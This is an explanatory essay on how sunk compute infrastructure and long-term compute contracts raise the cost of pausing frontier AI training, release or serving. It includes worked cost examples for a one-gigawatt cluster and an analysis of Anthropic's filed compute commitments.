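# Sunk compute infrastructure as pressure to keep training and deploying frontier AI models

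## How frontier compute is paid for and what a pause cannot save

Sunk compute infrastructure is the stock of data centers, specialized chips and power equipment that artificial intelligence (AI) companies have already paid for and could not sell for what it cost them. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, are developed by a few companies, namely OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, Meta and xAI. These companies sometimes have a reason to hold back. For example, a test may reveal a dangerous ability, or a government may ask for time. Critics argue that the money these companies have spent and promised to spend on computing power makes holding back so expensive that they will do it less often than they should.

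AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing power. That total takes the contracts at face value, including ceilings that buyers may never reach, so the amount buyers must pay is smaller. Outsiders cannot tell how much smaller, because most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public.

A company can hold back in three ways. It can put off training, the computation that produces a new model. It can finish a model but put off its release, keeping it inside the company or limiting it to a few selected customers. Or it can stop serving a released model, which means no longer running it for users (engineers also call serving "inference"). The costs of these decisions differ a good deal, and a company can make any one of them without the others.

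### Chips, buildings and power

Training and serving need much the same equipment. *Economics of the AI Build-Out* (Burch, 2025) lists AI chips, the network that joins them, main and backup power, and cooling. Chips and electricity cost the most, followed by land and water. A cluster is a large group of chips linked to work on one task, and the industry measures clusters and data centers by the electric power they draw. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that figure with the contracts builders have disclosed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

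One company rarely supplies all of this. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* describes a matchmaking process among firms that secure land and power, firms that build and run the sites, lenders, and end customers. The name on the building is therefore weak evidence of who loses money when the chips stop running.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover, such as the price paid for a chip minus its current resale value. An avoidable cost, such as electricity, stops if the activity stops. A commitment is a binding promise to pay for compute in the future. The company has not spent that money yet, but will find it hard to avoid spending it.

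### Four ways of holding compute

According to Epoch AI, Google and Meta mostly own the compute they use. An owner has already paid the chip supplier and the builder, so most of its costs are sunk before any pause. If it paid out of profits, it has no debt to repay. If it borrowed, directly or through a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to own one set of assets and the debt that paid for them), it owes interest and principal until the loan ends. A pause saves the owner some maintenance costs and the cost of electricity, except for any minimum charge in the power contract. Debt payments continue and the chips keep aging. Burch puts the working life of many of them at under three years.

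Under a long lease, the landlord owns the building and its power connection, and the tenant supplies the chips, which it buys or leases separately. Burch gives seven years as the average lease, so a tenant can owe rent on a hall for longer than its first set of chips lasts. The rent is due whether or not the chips run, so a pause again saves little besides power. Because a landlord may be reluctant to rely on a young company for that long, a richer company may add a backstop, a promise to cover the payments if the tenant defaults. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, describes Google's backstop for Anthropic's data center leases in Kentucky and argues that such a promise can also secure rights to the capacity. The backstop shifts the risk of default from the landlord to Google but does not reduce Anthropic's rent.

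Take-or-pay contracts cover working chips as well as buildings. A cloud company such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owns the equipment, and the customer reserves a block of it for years. *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment* (Sean, 2026) explains that the customer must pay once the block is delivered, whether or not it uses the chips. Until delivery, the commitment often does not appear on the customer's balance sheet. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the average length of its contracts as five years, up from four a year earlier. The company told shareholders that it builds only against signed contracts, so its lenders also rely on its customers' commitments. A customer that pauses saves almost nothing, and if the price includes electricity, the cloud company keeps any saving on power.

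A third party can also guarantee payment for compute. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* reports a $6.3 billion agreement that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to pay for capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell.

With on-demand rental, the cloud company owns the chips and the customer pays by the hour, with no duty to continue. When the customer stops, the bill stops. The critics' comparison depends on a company of this kind, one that rents as it goes, and at frontier scale it is probably close to imaginary. CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out" in August 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. The shortest deals in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison still bind the customer for three to six months, and they are expensive:

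| How long the contract binds the buyer | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| An initial period, then 90 days' notice | $22 million to $50 million (a bank's estimate) |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Compute that a customer can give up within months costs two to four times as much as compute under a five-year commitment, although some of the gap must reflect the 2026 chip shortage rather than the value of flexibility. At the prices in the bottom row, five years of a gigawatt costs between $48 billion and $94 billion, against about $50 billion to build one. The range is rough because one of the contracts counts only the power that reaches the computers. A customer who signs a five-year contract takes on a bill about as large as the owner's, or larger, and has no chips to sell at the end.

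Who owns the chips therefore matters less than who must pay the fixed costs. Anthropic mostly rents its compute, but AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of its contract value as non-cancelable unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's own customers have no such obligation, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns of heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows. An owner may be able to get out of its fixed costs through redeployment, which means moving chips to another use or customer. For example, Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed to rent an entire data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

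### From fixed bills to pressure

Laid out in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A developer buys or reserves compute years ahead, in quantities that make sense only if its revenue keeps growing fast.
2. Most of the resulting bill stays the same whether the chips work or stand idle.
3. The money to meet it comes from customers, who pay for models in service and pay more for better ones, and from investors, who pay for expected growth.
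4. A pause cuts the income, or the expectation of income, and hardly touches the bill.
5. The same pause would cost less to a company that rented on demand, since its bill would fall along with its income.
6. Faced with the same evidence of danger, the company with the fixed bill will therefore pause less often, for a shorter time, or only on stronger evidence.

The conclusion is about a difference between companies. A company with a fixed bill may still pause at almost any price if its worries are strong enough or its regulator is strict enough. The argument holds even if managers care about safety.

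The standard objection, from introductory economics, is that money lost whatever one decides should not affect the decision. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate the rule with two friends who hold tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket and stays home. The other paid twelve dollars and wants to go to avoid wasting it, though he has lost the twelve dollars either way. "Only incremental costs should influence decisions, not sunk costs," they write.

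Suppose a company is considering a month's pause. Let R be the revenue it would lose, A the avoidable cost it would save, and F everything it has paid or must pay regardless. Let S be the value to the company of the harm the pause would avert. Carrying on yields R − A − F, and pausing yields S − F, so the company should pause whenever S is greater than R − A. F does not affect the decision, whether it consists of sunk costs or of commitments the company cannot exit. Read strictly, then, the objection rules out the promised hundreds of billions as a reason to carry on, as well as those already spent. Defenders of the critics' argument have four quite different replies.

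### Running costs and cash

One reply uses the objection's own algebra. Suppose two companies have identical models, and each earns $100 million a month and spends $80 million a month on compute (invented figures). The first rents on demand and can avoid the whole $80 million, so a month's pause costs it $20 million. The second owns its chips and can avoid only $10 million of electricity and upkeep, so the same pause costs it $90 million. If a pause is worth $50 million to each company, the renter should pause and the owner should continue. Neither has made a mistake about sunk costs. Buying the chips moved $70 million out of A and into F, so using them is better than leaving them idle in a much wider range of circumstances. A take-or-pay customer is in the same position as the owner, or a slightly worse one if its price includes power.

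This reply concerns both sunk costs and commitments, and it is weakest when idle chips can be redeployed. If the owner can rent its idle chips to another company for $60 million, the pause costs it $30 million, close to the renter's figure. That looked feasible in 2026, when CoreWeave had no spare capacity and Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May. But a customer's contract may forbid subletting, and if several large developers paused together, the tenants most able to take a whole cluster would be gone.

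The textbook firm can always borrow against its later profits, so it survives any pause worth making, but a real company has to pay its rent and interest every month out of the cash it has. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month. A year earlier they were about twice its revenue. The ratio improved because revenue grew while these costs did not move with demand, and it would worsen if revenue fell. For a company in that position, F matters again because it limits how long the company can pause. Without new money, the longest pause it can survive is its cash in hand divided by its monthly shortfall.

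The cash reply concerns only future obligations. A company that bought its chips out of profits could have the largest sunk costs in the industry and face none of this pressure. The cash problem also has a different remedy. A lender or cloud supplier could ease it by deferring payments for the length of a pause, but the incentive to use chips that cost little to run would remain.

### Capacity as a signal to rivals

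So far we have treated the company as deciding alone. Economists have long argued that when a firm spends money it cannot recover, its rivals change what they expect of it, and that firms sometimes spend for that reason. In the standard model, from Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979; journal article 1980), an established firm faces one possible entrant. The established firm first installs capacity k. The rival then decides whether to enter, and if it does, the two compete.

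*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of University of Ferrara lecture slides on the model, gives the established firm's total cost as f + rk + wx when its output x stays within its capacity k, and f + (w + r)x when it has to expand. Here f is a fixed cost, r is the cost of a unit of capacity, and w is the cost of running that unit. An extra unit of output within existing capacity therefore costs the established firm only w, while an entrant that has built nothing yet pays w + r for every unit. Once the capacity is built, the established firm's best response to competition is to produce more than it otherwise would, and the rival can see this before it enters.

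If the rival would lose money even against an established firm that had built no capacity in advance, it stays out, and the established firm needs no strategy. If the rival would profit even against a firm with a great deal of capacity, it enters anyway. Between these cases, there is a level of capacity at which the rival would just break even, and the established firm must decide whether building that much is worth more than sharing the market. In an earlier model by Michael Spence, firms keep idle capacity to deter entry. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, explains that Dixit traced this result to a threat the firm would have no interest in carrying out. In Dixit's model, the firm uses all the capacity it builds.

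Applied to AI, the model suggests that a developer with a finished cluster will compete hard because competing now costs it little, and that rivals will plan on that basis. This holds only to the extent that the spending is irreversible. *Entry Deterrence Macroeconomic Equilibria* (2024) repeats the condition that buying equipment signals staying power only if the firm cannot resell it. Frontier clusters in 2026 met that condition poorly because their owners could easily rent them out. Ramey shows in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* that if the established firm also has large fixed costs that it could avoid by leaving the market, a bold entrant can build big and drive it out, so the established firm does better to start with less capacity. A developer whose leases are easy to cancel would be in that weaker position.

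I would not want to lean on the match too heavily either way, 

since Dixit's market has one established firm and one newcomer, and several AI developers were building at the same time for customers they could not yet fully supply.

### People who have already paid

The remaining reply is that sunk costs influence decisions even though they should not. In Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), as summarized by Arkes and Blumer, business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into it than those whose earlier choice had succeeded.

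Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk cost effect with real purchases. They randomly assigned the first 60 season-ticket buyers at the Ohio University Theater to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They dropped six people who were buying as couples, then counted ticket stubs over a season of ten plays. In the first half of the season, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. All three groups could see the same plays and had nothing more to pay, so the price already paid is the likely cause of the gap. The gap was no longer significant in the second half. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and the first-half difference passed only a one-sided test, so this is suggestive evidence of an effect that fades within months.

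The effects were larger in their questionnaires. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. When $10 million had already been invested and the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 would spend the last tenth of the budget. Only 10 of 60 would start the same project with the company's last $1 million. Students told that the $10 million had already been invested also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41 percent against 34. Having taken economics courses made no difference.

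Later attempts to replicate Staw's study have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) gives Staw partial support. All of this evidence comes from individuals, mostly students, rather than boards with finance departments, so measurements from oil, mining and nuclear power are better evidence about companies. Escalation has the weakest support of the four replies and is the only one that depends on people reasoning badly.

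Sunk costs may still influence people outside the company. A company can ignore them in its own decisions and still expect a legislature to take them into account. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop the projects once there were "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground."

### Training, release and serving

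The four replies have different implications for training. Low running costs are a reason to keep the chips busy, but serving customers does that as well as training does. While customers are waiting for capacity, a company can move a cluster from training to serving with little immediate loss. Cash pressure may even favor this, since a training run brings in no money in the month it happens, although investors who paid for growth will eventually expect the next model. Rivalry favors continued training, because a developer that expects its competitors to keep training will fear losing its customers next year. Escalation should be strongest for a run that is nearly complete, which resembles the unfinished plane.

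At release, a model's training cost is entirely sunk, and the only large cost the company can still avoid is the compute to serve it. The cost of a delay depends on whether that compute would otherwise be used. If it would be serving older models, the company loses only the difference in price; if it would sit idle, the company loses nearly all the new model's revenue. Revenue and competition both push companies to release early, especially when a competitor has just released a better model. Escalation here would mean that people who paid for a model overrate its readiness. The seven-point effect among the airline students is small, but it could matter because release decisions are often close.

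The pressure from fixed costs is strongest in serving models. A company that withdraws a popular model loses its revenue at once and saves mainly electricity, a small part of the cost of a gigawatt of compute. It still owes the same monthly payments, and customers who are free to leave can switch to a rival the same day. Escalation of commitment adds little to this pressure, because there is no project to finish.

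If the argument for pressure is right, companies with large fixed bills should be most willing to give up training runs, less willing to give up releases, and least willing to withdraw models already in service, at least while compute is scarce. A pause in training during a shortage is therefore weak evidence against the argument, because the company can use the chips to serve paying customers instead. Withholding a finished model that the company could sell and has the capacity to serve would be stronger evidence.

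## What a 90-day pause costs on a one-gigawatt cluster

This example uses a one-gigawatt cluster at Jensen Huang's price of $50 billion. The Information gives that price as a maximum, so this is an expensive site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The example assumes similar proportions, with $35 billion for chips and servers and $15 billion for buildings and power equipment. Bernstein's analysts also put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

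Companies spread such costs over the years they expect to use the equipment, which accountants call depreciation. Five years for the chips and 15 for the buildings are assumptions, as is an electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour. With every chip at full power all month, the costs are:

| Item | Basis | Cost per month | Does a pause stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $35 billion over 5 years | $583 million | No |
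| Buildings and power equipment | $15 billion over 15 years | $83 million | No |
| Electricity | 730,000 megawatt-hours at $60 | $44 million | Yes |
| Total | | $710 million | About 6 percent of it |

Epoch AI modeled a typical one-gigawatt site owned by a large American cloud company, using different inputs: electricity at $83 per megawatt-hour, chips running at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent more power for cooling and other overheads. With those inputs, electricity costs about $49 million a month. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about $710 million a month. The match with the earlier estimate is partly luck, because Epoch AI's total includes upkeep, staff, taxes and the cost of capital.

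Interest is the largest cost missing from the table. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $1,147 million of depreciation and amortization and $536 million of net interest in the first quarter of 2026. An owner that paid interest in the same proportion to depreciation would owe about $310 million a month on top of the $710 million, and the avoidable share would fall to about 4 percent.

Depreciation is an accounting charge that requires no cash payment. If an owner borrowed the whole $50 billion and repays the loan as the equipment loses value, principal and interest come to about $980 million a month. An owner without debt has no further payments to make on the equipment.

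### The loss test and the cash test

The loss test measures how much worse off a pause leaves the company:

**Loss = months × (value of the paused use − running costs saved − contract payments avoided − income from redeployment)**

The cash test measures how long the company could keep going:

**Months it can last = cash ÷ (monthly fixed bill + other costs − remaining revenue)**

Suppose a company rents the whole gigawatt and uses half the chips to serve customers and half to train its next model. It pays $1 billion a month, which is toward the lower end of the range for five-year contracts. If its compute costs are 55 percent of revenue, as Anthropic's are, its revenue is $1.8 billion a month, all of it from serving. Its other costs are $400 million a month and it has $7 billion in cash, though these last two figures are only assumptions.

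Training is harder to value because it earns nothing at the time. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) used a rate of $2.40 an hour for each H100, an Nvidia chip of the generation that came out in 2022, to price the computing a company loses while a new site waits for electricity. A site with 100,000 of these chips needs about 131 megawatts, so half a gigawatt holds about 380,000, and leaving them idle wastes about $0.7 billion of computing a month. That is a minimum, because a company that valued its own use of the chips at less than the market rent would do better to rent them out.

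The true figure could be several times higher. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. At $12 an hour per chip, a rent SemiAnalysis used in its forecasts in November 2026, half a gigawatt of these chips would bring in $2.1 billion a month. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also supports a higher figure, estimating that a data center can earn back its cost in about a year at on-demand prices. But those prices are for small blocks of chips, and no one has shown that a tenant would pay them for a gigawatt.

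### Four ways of holding the same cluster

Pausing both training and serving loses $2.5 billion a month ($0.7 billion for training and $1.8 billion for serving), or $7.5 billion over 90 days. All three renters in the comparison pay $1 billion a month, including power, so that only their contract terms differ. In reality, renters with flexible contracts would pay much more.

| Who holds the compute | Saved in 90 days | Loss from the pause | Months the cash lasts |
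|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no debt | $0.1 billion (electricity) | $7.4 billion | 17.5 |
| Owner, all borrowed | $0.1 billion (electricity) | $7.4 billion | 5 |
| Take-or-pay customer | Nothing | $7.5 billion | 5 |
| Customer with a 90-day exit clause | Nothing | $7.5 billion | 10 |
| On-demand renter | $3 billion (rent) | $4.5 billion, if the chips are still there afterward | 17.5 |

The two tests rank the companies differently. The owner without debt loses nearly as much as anyone, but it can last as long as the on-demand renter because it has only its other costs to pay. The take-or-pay customer does badly on both tests. Most real companies have several kinds of compute and would fall between the rows. CoreWeave's $2.2 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of March 2026 would have covered only about four months of interest and debt repayments at that quarter's pace, with no revenue, new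 borrowing or other costs.

The exit clause saves money only if the pause lasts longer than 90 days or the company planned it three months ahead. A customer that gives notice on the first day of a 90-day pause pays in full until the last day and then has no chips, so it would do better to keep the idle cluster and pay for it. Over a six-month pause, the clause saves $3 billion, while an on-demand renter saves $6 billion. The table's ten months for the customer with the exit clause are based on it giving notice at once. The cluster bill stops after three months, and the remaining cash covers staff and other costs for seven more, but the company would have to find new chips before it could earn anything.

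The on-demand renter has the same problem from the first day, since another customer can take its chips as soon as it lets them go. Each month it waits for chips after the pause costs it $1.5 billion, so a wait of about two months would wipe out its advantage over the owner. In early 2026 the wait would probably have been longer. SemiAnalysis found that providers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and that half the providers it asked for as few as 64 chips had none. Customers with on-demand chips kept them even after prices rose. A renter that keeps paying for idle chips for fear of losing them loses as much as the take-or-pay customer.

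Resuming after the pause could also cost more if GPU rental prices rise. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour.

An owner can cut its loss by renting the cluster out. If it takes a month to find a tenant and then receives $1 billion a month for the other two, its loss falls from $7.4 billion to about $5.5 billion. Some customers can do the same, and SemiAnalysis had heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet them. Finding a tenant is easiest in a shortage, but that is also when an on-demand renter that gives up its chips has the most trouble getting them back. In a glut, the owner struggles to find a tenant and the renter can return whenever it likes. The critics' contrast between a company with fixed bills and one that rents as it goes is therefore strongest in a glut and nearly disappears in a severe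 shortage.

### What the company pauses

A company would rarely stop everything. For the take-or-pay customer, narrower pauses of 90 days cost much less:

| What stops | Assumption | Loss over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | No revenue at all | $7.5 billion |
| Training only | The training chips sit idle | $2.1 billion |
| Training only | The chips move to serving, and revenue rises 8 percent | $1.7 billion |
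| Training only | The chips move to serving and earn half as much as those already there | Gain of $0.6 billion |
| Release only | The new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent | $1.1 billion |

In any of the narrower pauses, the company's monthly revenue of $1.8 billion would still exceed its monthly bills of $1.4 billion, so it could continue the pause without running out of cash. An on-demand renter that stopped training and gave up half the cluster would lose $0.6 billion, while an owner that left the same chips idle would lose about $2 billion.

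The company breaks even on a training pause if the chips it moves to serving earn about 39 cents for every dollar that the existing serving chips earn. Above that rate, the company gains from pausing, which is a reason to doubt the input. A company that trained a model when it could have earned $0.9 billion a month by serving more customers presumably thought the training was worth at least that much. The true loss would then be larger than the $0.7 billion figure implies, particularly if rivals continue to train.

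A release pause costs about the same whether the company owns or rents its compute. The chips keep serving the older model, so an owner still pays for electricity and a renter still pays rent. The ownership or rental terms matter only if the company has taken on extra capacity for the launch. A customer that had reserved another quarter of a gigawatt on a take-or-pay contract would pay $0.75 billion over the 90 days for idle chips, unless it could use them for its existing models.

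### Where the training chips can go

Whether it pays to move chips from training to serving depends first on the network. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so its owner has paid for fast connections across the whole site. Serving a model usually needs fast connections only within a rack or a few racks, so that spending earns little once training stops. *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said in late November that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk has an interest in these prices because his company rents out chips, but if he is right, a training cluster loses part of its value when its owner divides it up for serving. Some clusters are a poor fit for training anyway. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin,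 2026) reports that SpaceX rented out the cluster after running into network delays and mismatched chips.

The type of chip also matters. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still offer the best value for some training work, but the largest mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the model for each request, ran best on newer systems that link 72 chips into one unit. A company that trained on H100s could use them for smaller models but might not want to serve its best model on them.

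There must also be customers. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use of large AI models rose 79 percent in November 2026 while average prices fell 39 percent, so total spending rose only 8 percent, the figure used in the table. That figure covers the whole market in a month of price cuts, and a single company with a waiting list could do much better. Spending records from the payments company Ramp show a similar slowdown among American businesses. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that their token spending rose 42 percent in July, 1.5 percent in August and September together, and 1.65 percent in October. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, suggested that much business work does not need a smarter model, so further price cuts bring in little new demand. By mid-November,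 though, weekly spending was 12 percent higher than a month earlier.

The company could also use the chips for safety research. Much of this work involves running a finished model many times to see how it behaves, or training small models to test an idea, and neither needs the whole network. Safety research brings in no revenue, so in the loss test the income from redeployment is zero and the training pause still costs the take-or-pay customer $2.1 billion. But because the other bills are fixed, using the chips adds very little cost. An owner would pay about $22 million a month for the electricity to run half a gigawatt, and a take-or-pay customer would pay nothing more. Staff are more likely than money to be the limit, since few safety teams could find good uses for 380,000 chips at short notice. If the research resolved the question that caused the pause, it could also shorten the pause.

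### Three-year chips and six-year chips

All of this assumes that the chips last five years, and investors dispute that figure. Different lives change the monthly total a good deal:

| Chip life | Chip cost per month | Monthly total | Avoidable share | Share of chip life in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $972 million | $1,099 million | 4.0 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 5 years | $583 million | $710 million | 6.2 percent | 5.0 percent |
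| 6 years | $486 million | $613 million | 7.1 percent | 4.2 percent |

The annual cost in Epoch AI's model likewise rises from about $8.5 billion to $13 billion with a three-year life and falls to $7 billion with a seven-year life.

The loss test excludes depreciation, so chip life does not change its result directly. The cash test changes if the lender wants repayment before the chips wear out. Assuming the same interest, an owner that borrowed everything could last about four months with three-year chips, five with five-year chips and five and a half with six-year chips. Shorter chip life therefore weakens a company's finances in a pause, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

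Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips last. The companies generally assume five or six years, where three or four was once common. *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar) argues for one to three, partly because chips wear out and partly because newer chips outcompete them. An unnamed Google architect judged that chips at 60 to 70 percent utilization survive one or two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. Nvidia's newer GB200 serves models four to five times as fast as the H100.

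The claim about physical wear looks weak. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that chips at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, work intensively for five to six years, busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, and then do lighter work for several more. Jean Zay is a single research machine, not a commercial fleet, but its chips were busier than those the architect had in mind and lasted about twice as long as the architect's maximum.

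Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies' estimates on other grounds. In accounting, a chip's useful life is how long a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can honestly give different answers for the same chip. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised most of its servers to five and a half. Companies that overestimate also have to record the loss eventually, as Amazon's charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early suggests. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

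*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), an accounting professor's attempt to reconstruct Meta's stock of chips, distinguishes values that the two sides conflate. A chip's book value is its cost minus depreciation to date, its value in use is the cash it will help the company earn, and its exit value is what a buyer would pay today. In a pause, the company gives up value in use and can get back the exit value by selling the chips, or rent by leasing them out. The quarrel with Burry is mostly about book value, which affects neither amount.

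### What older chips sell and rent for

Resale prices partly support the longer estimates of chip life. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for two generations of Nvidia data center chips. By March 2026, an A100, released in 2020, sold for $1,900, or 84 percent below its original price. An A100 bought at launch would by then have had a book value of zero on a five-year depreciation schedule and almost zero on a six-year one, so the resale price suggests a useful life of more than three years. However, a V100, released in 2018, sold for only $60, a fall of more than 99 percent, which fits the paper's finding that prices fall faster as chips age. These are also prices for single chips.

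Nick Robbins, a CoreWeave vice president, told The Information's panel that V100s and A100s still generate strong returns. A $60 resale price does not contradict his claim, because a chip that is already installed and connected can earn rent that a loose one on eBay cannot. Robbins has an interest in saying so, since CoreWeave's business depends on its old chips staying in demand.

Rents are better evidence of what a pause would cost, and they were strong for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that owners were renewing H100 contracts at the prices customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. Customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour for H100s in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53.

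Rental prices then fell, at least for a few weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes an index of actual rental deals in which the price of the H200, a close successor to the H100, had fallen 16 percent since early November. The newer B300 had fallen 24 percent since mid-October. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of recent chips by 20 to 35 percent. It also offered about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic had decided not to keep, for about $5 an hour when the market price was $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. The fall was uneven, and by November 28 the B200's price was rising again, to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An owner planning to cover the cost of a pause by renting out its chips would have expected noticeably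 less income in late November than in October.

How much of a pause's cost is permanent also depends on why chips go out of use. If they wear out, a 90-day pause might add 90 days to the end of their life, and the company would recover some of the lost use. If newer chips make them obsolete, the lost months are gone. The Jean Zay record suggests that obsolescence matters more. Even if wear were the cause, the company would recover little, because the extra months would come when the chips were old. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised rents in November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips and $1.06 for the oldest group, so three months recovered at the end would be worth about a fifth of three months lost at the start.

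## Anthropic: renting most of its compute and owing hundreds of billions for it

Anthropic is in much the same position as the take-or-pay customer in the worked example. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so it has almost no sunk costs in the strict sense. If renting compute left a developer free to stop, Anthropic should be among the freest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, makes it possible to check whether it is. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and had amended it three times by November 17.

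### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in October, and readers calculated their own totals. Kahn produced two, and others came from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic filled in the number on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and raised it slightly eight days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

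| Source | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | At least $475 billion | Purchases from cloud companies |
| Forlini | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals, plus Google chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| Tully | $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| Kahn | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | Roughly $800 billion | All compute commitments |
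| Anthropic, November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
| Anthropic, November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Contracts with four companies make up $389.9 billion of Kahn's lower figure: Amazon ($110.0 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX ($120.5 billion). Smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda account for the rest. Although the figure is worded as "at least", the SpaceXAI part is a maximum, because either side can end those deals early. Kahn's higher figure adds $125.2 billion of rent on chips that Anthropic leases for itself and $150 billion for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. The $150 billion is the top of Anthropic's own estimate, which starts at $125 billion.

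Mowshowitz's figure is harder to trace, but it is close to the sum of three amounts in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026): $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and about $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic added afterward. These add up to about $832 billion, but they partly overlap, so the true total was somewhat lower.

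The November figures replace all of these. They still leave out the Google chips for 2028 to 2031, because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Including the estimated cost of those chips, Anthropic's commitments exceed $1 trillion.

### What Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity

Anthropic's firmest commitment is its minimum spending with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft through June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. All three contracts allow an early exit only for a serious breach by the supplier, though Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

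The total is larger if it includes other contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. Tully puts these at 70 percent of the $630 billion, or the $441.7 billion in AIStockWire's list. The SpaceXAI deals alone would account for most of the remaining $188 billion.

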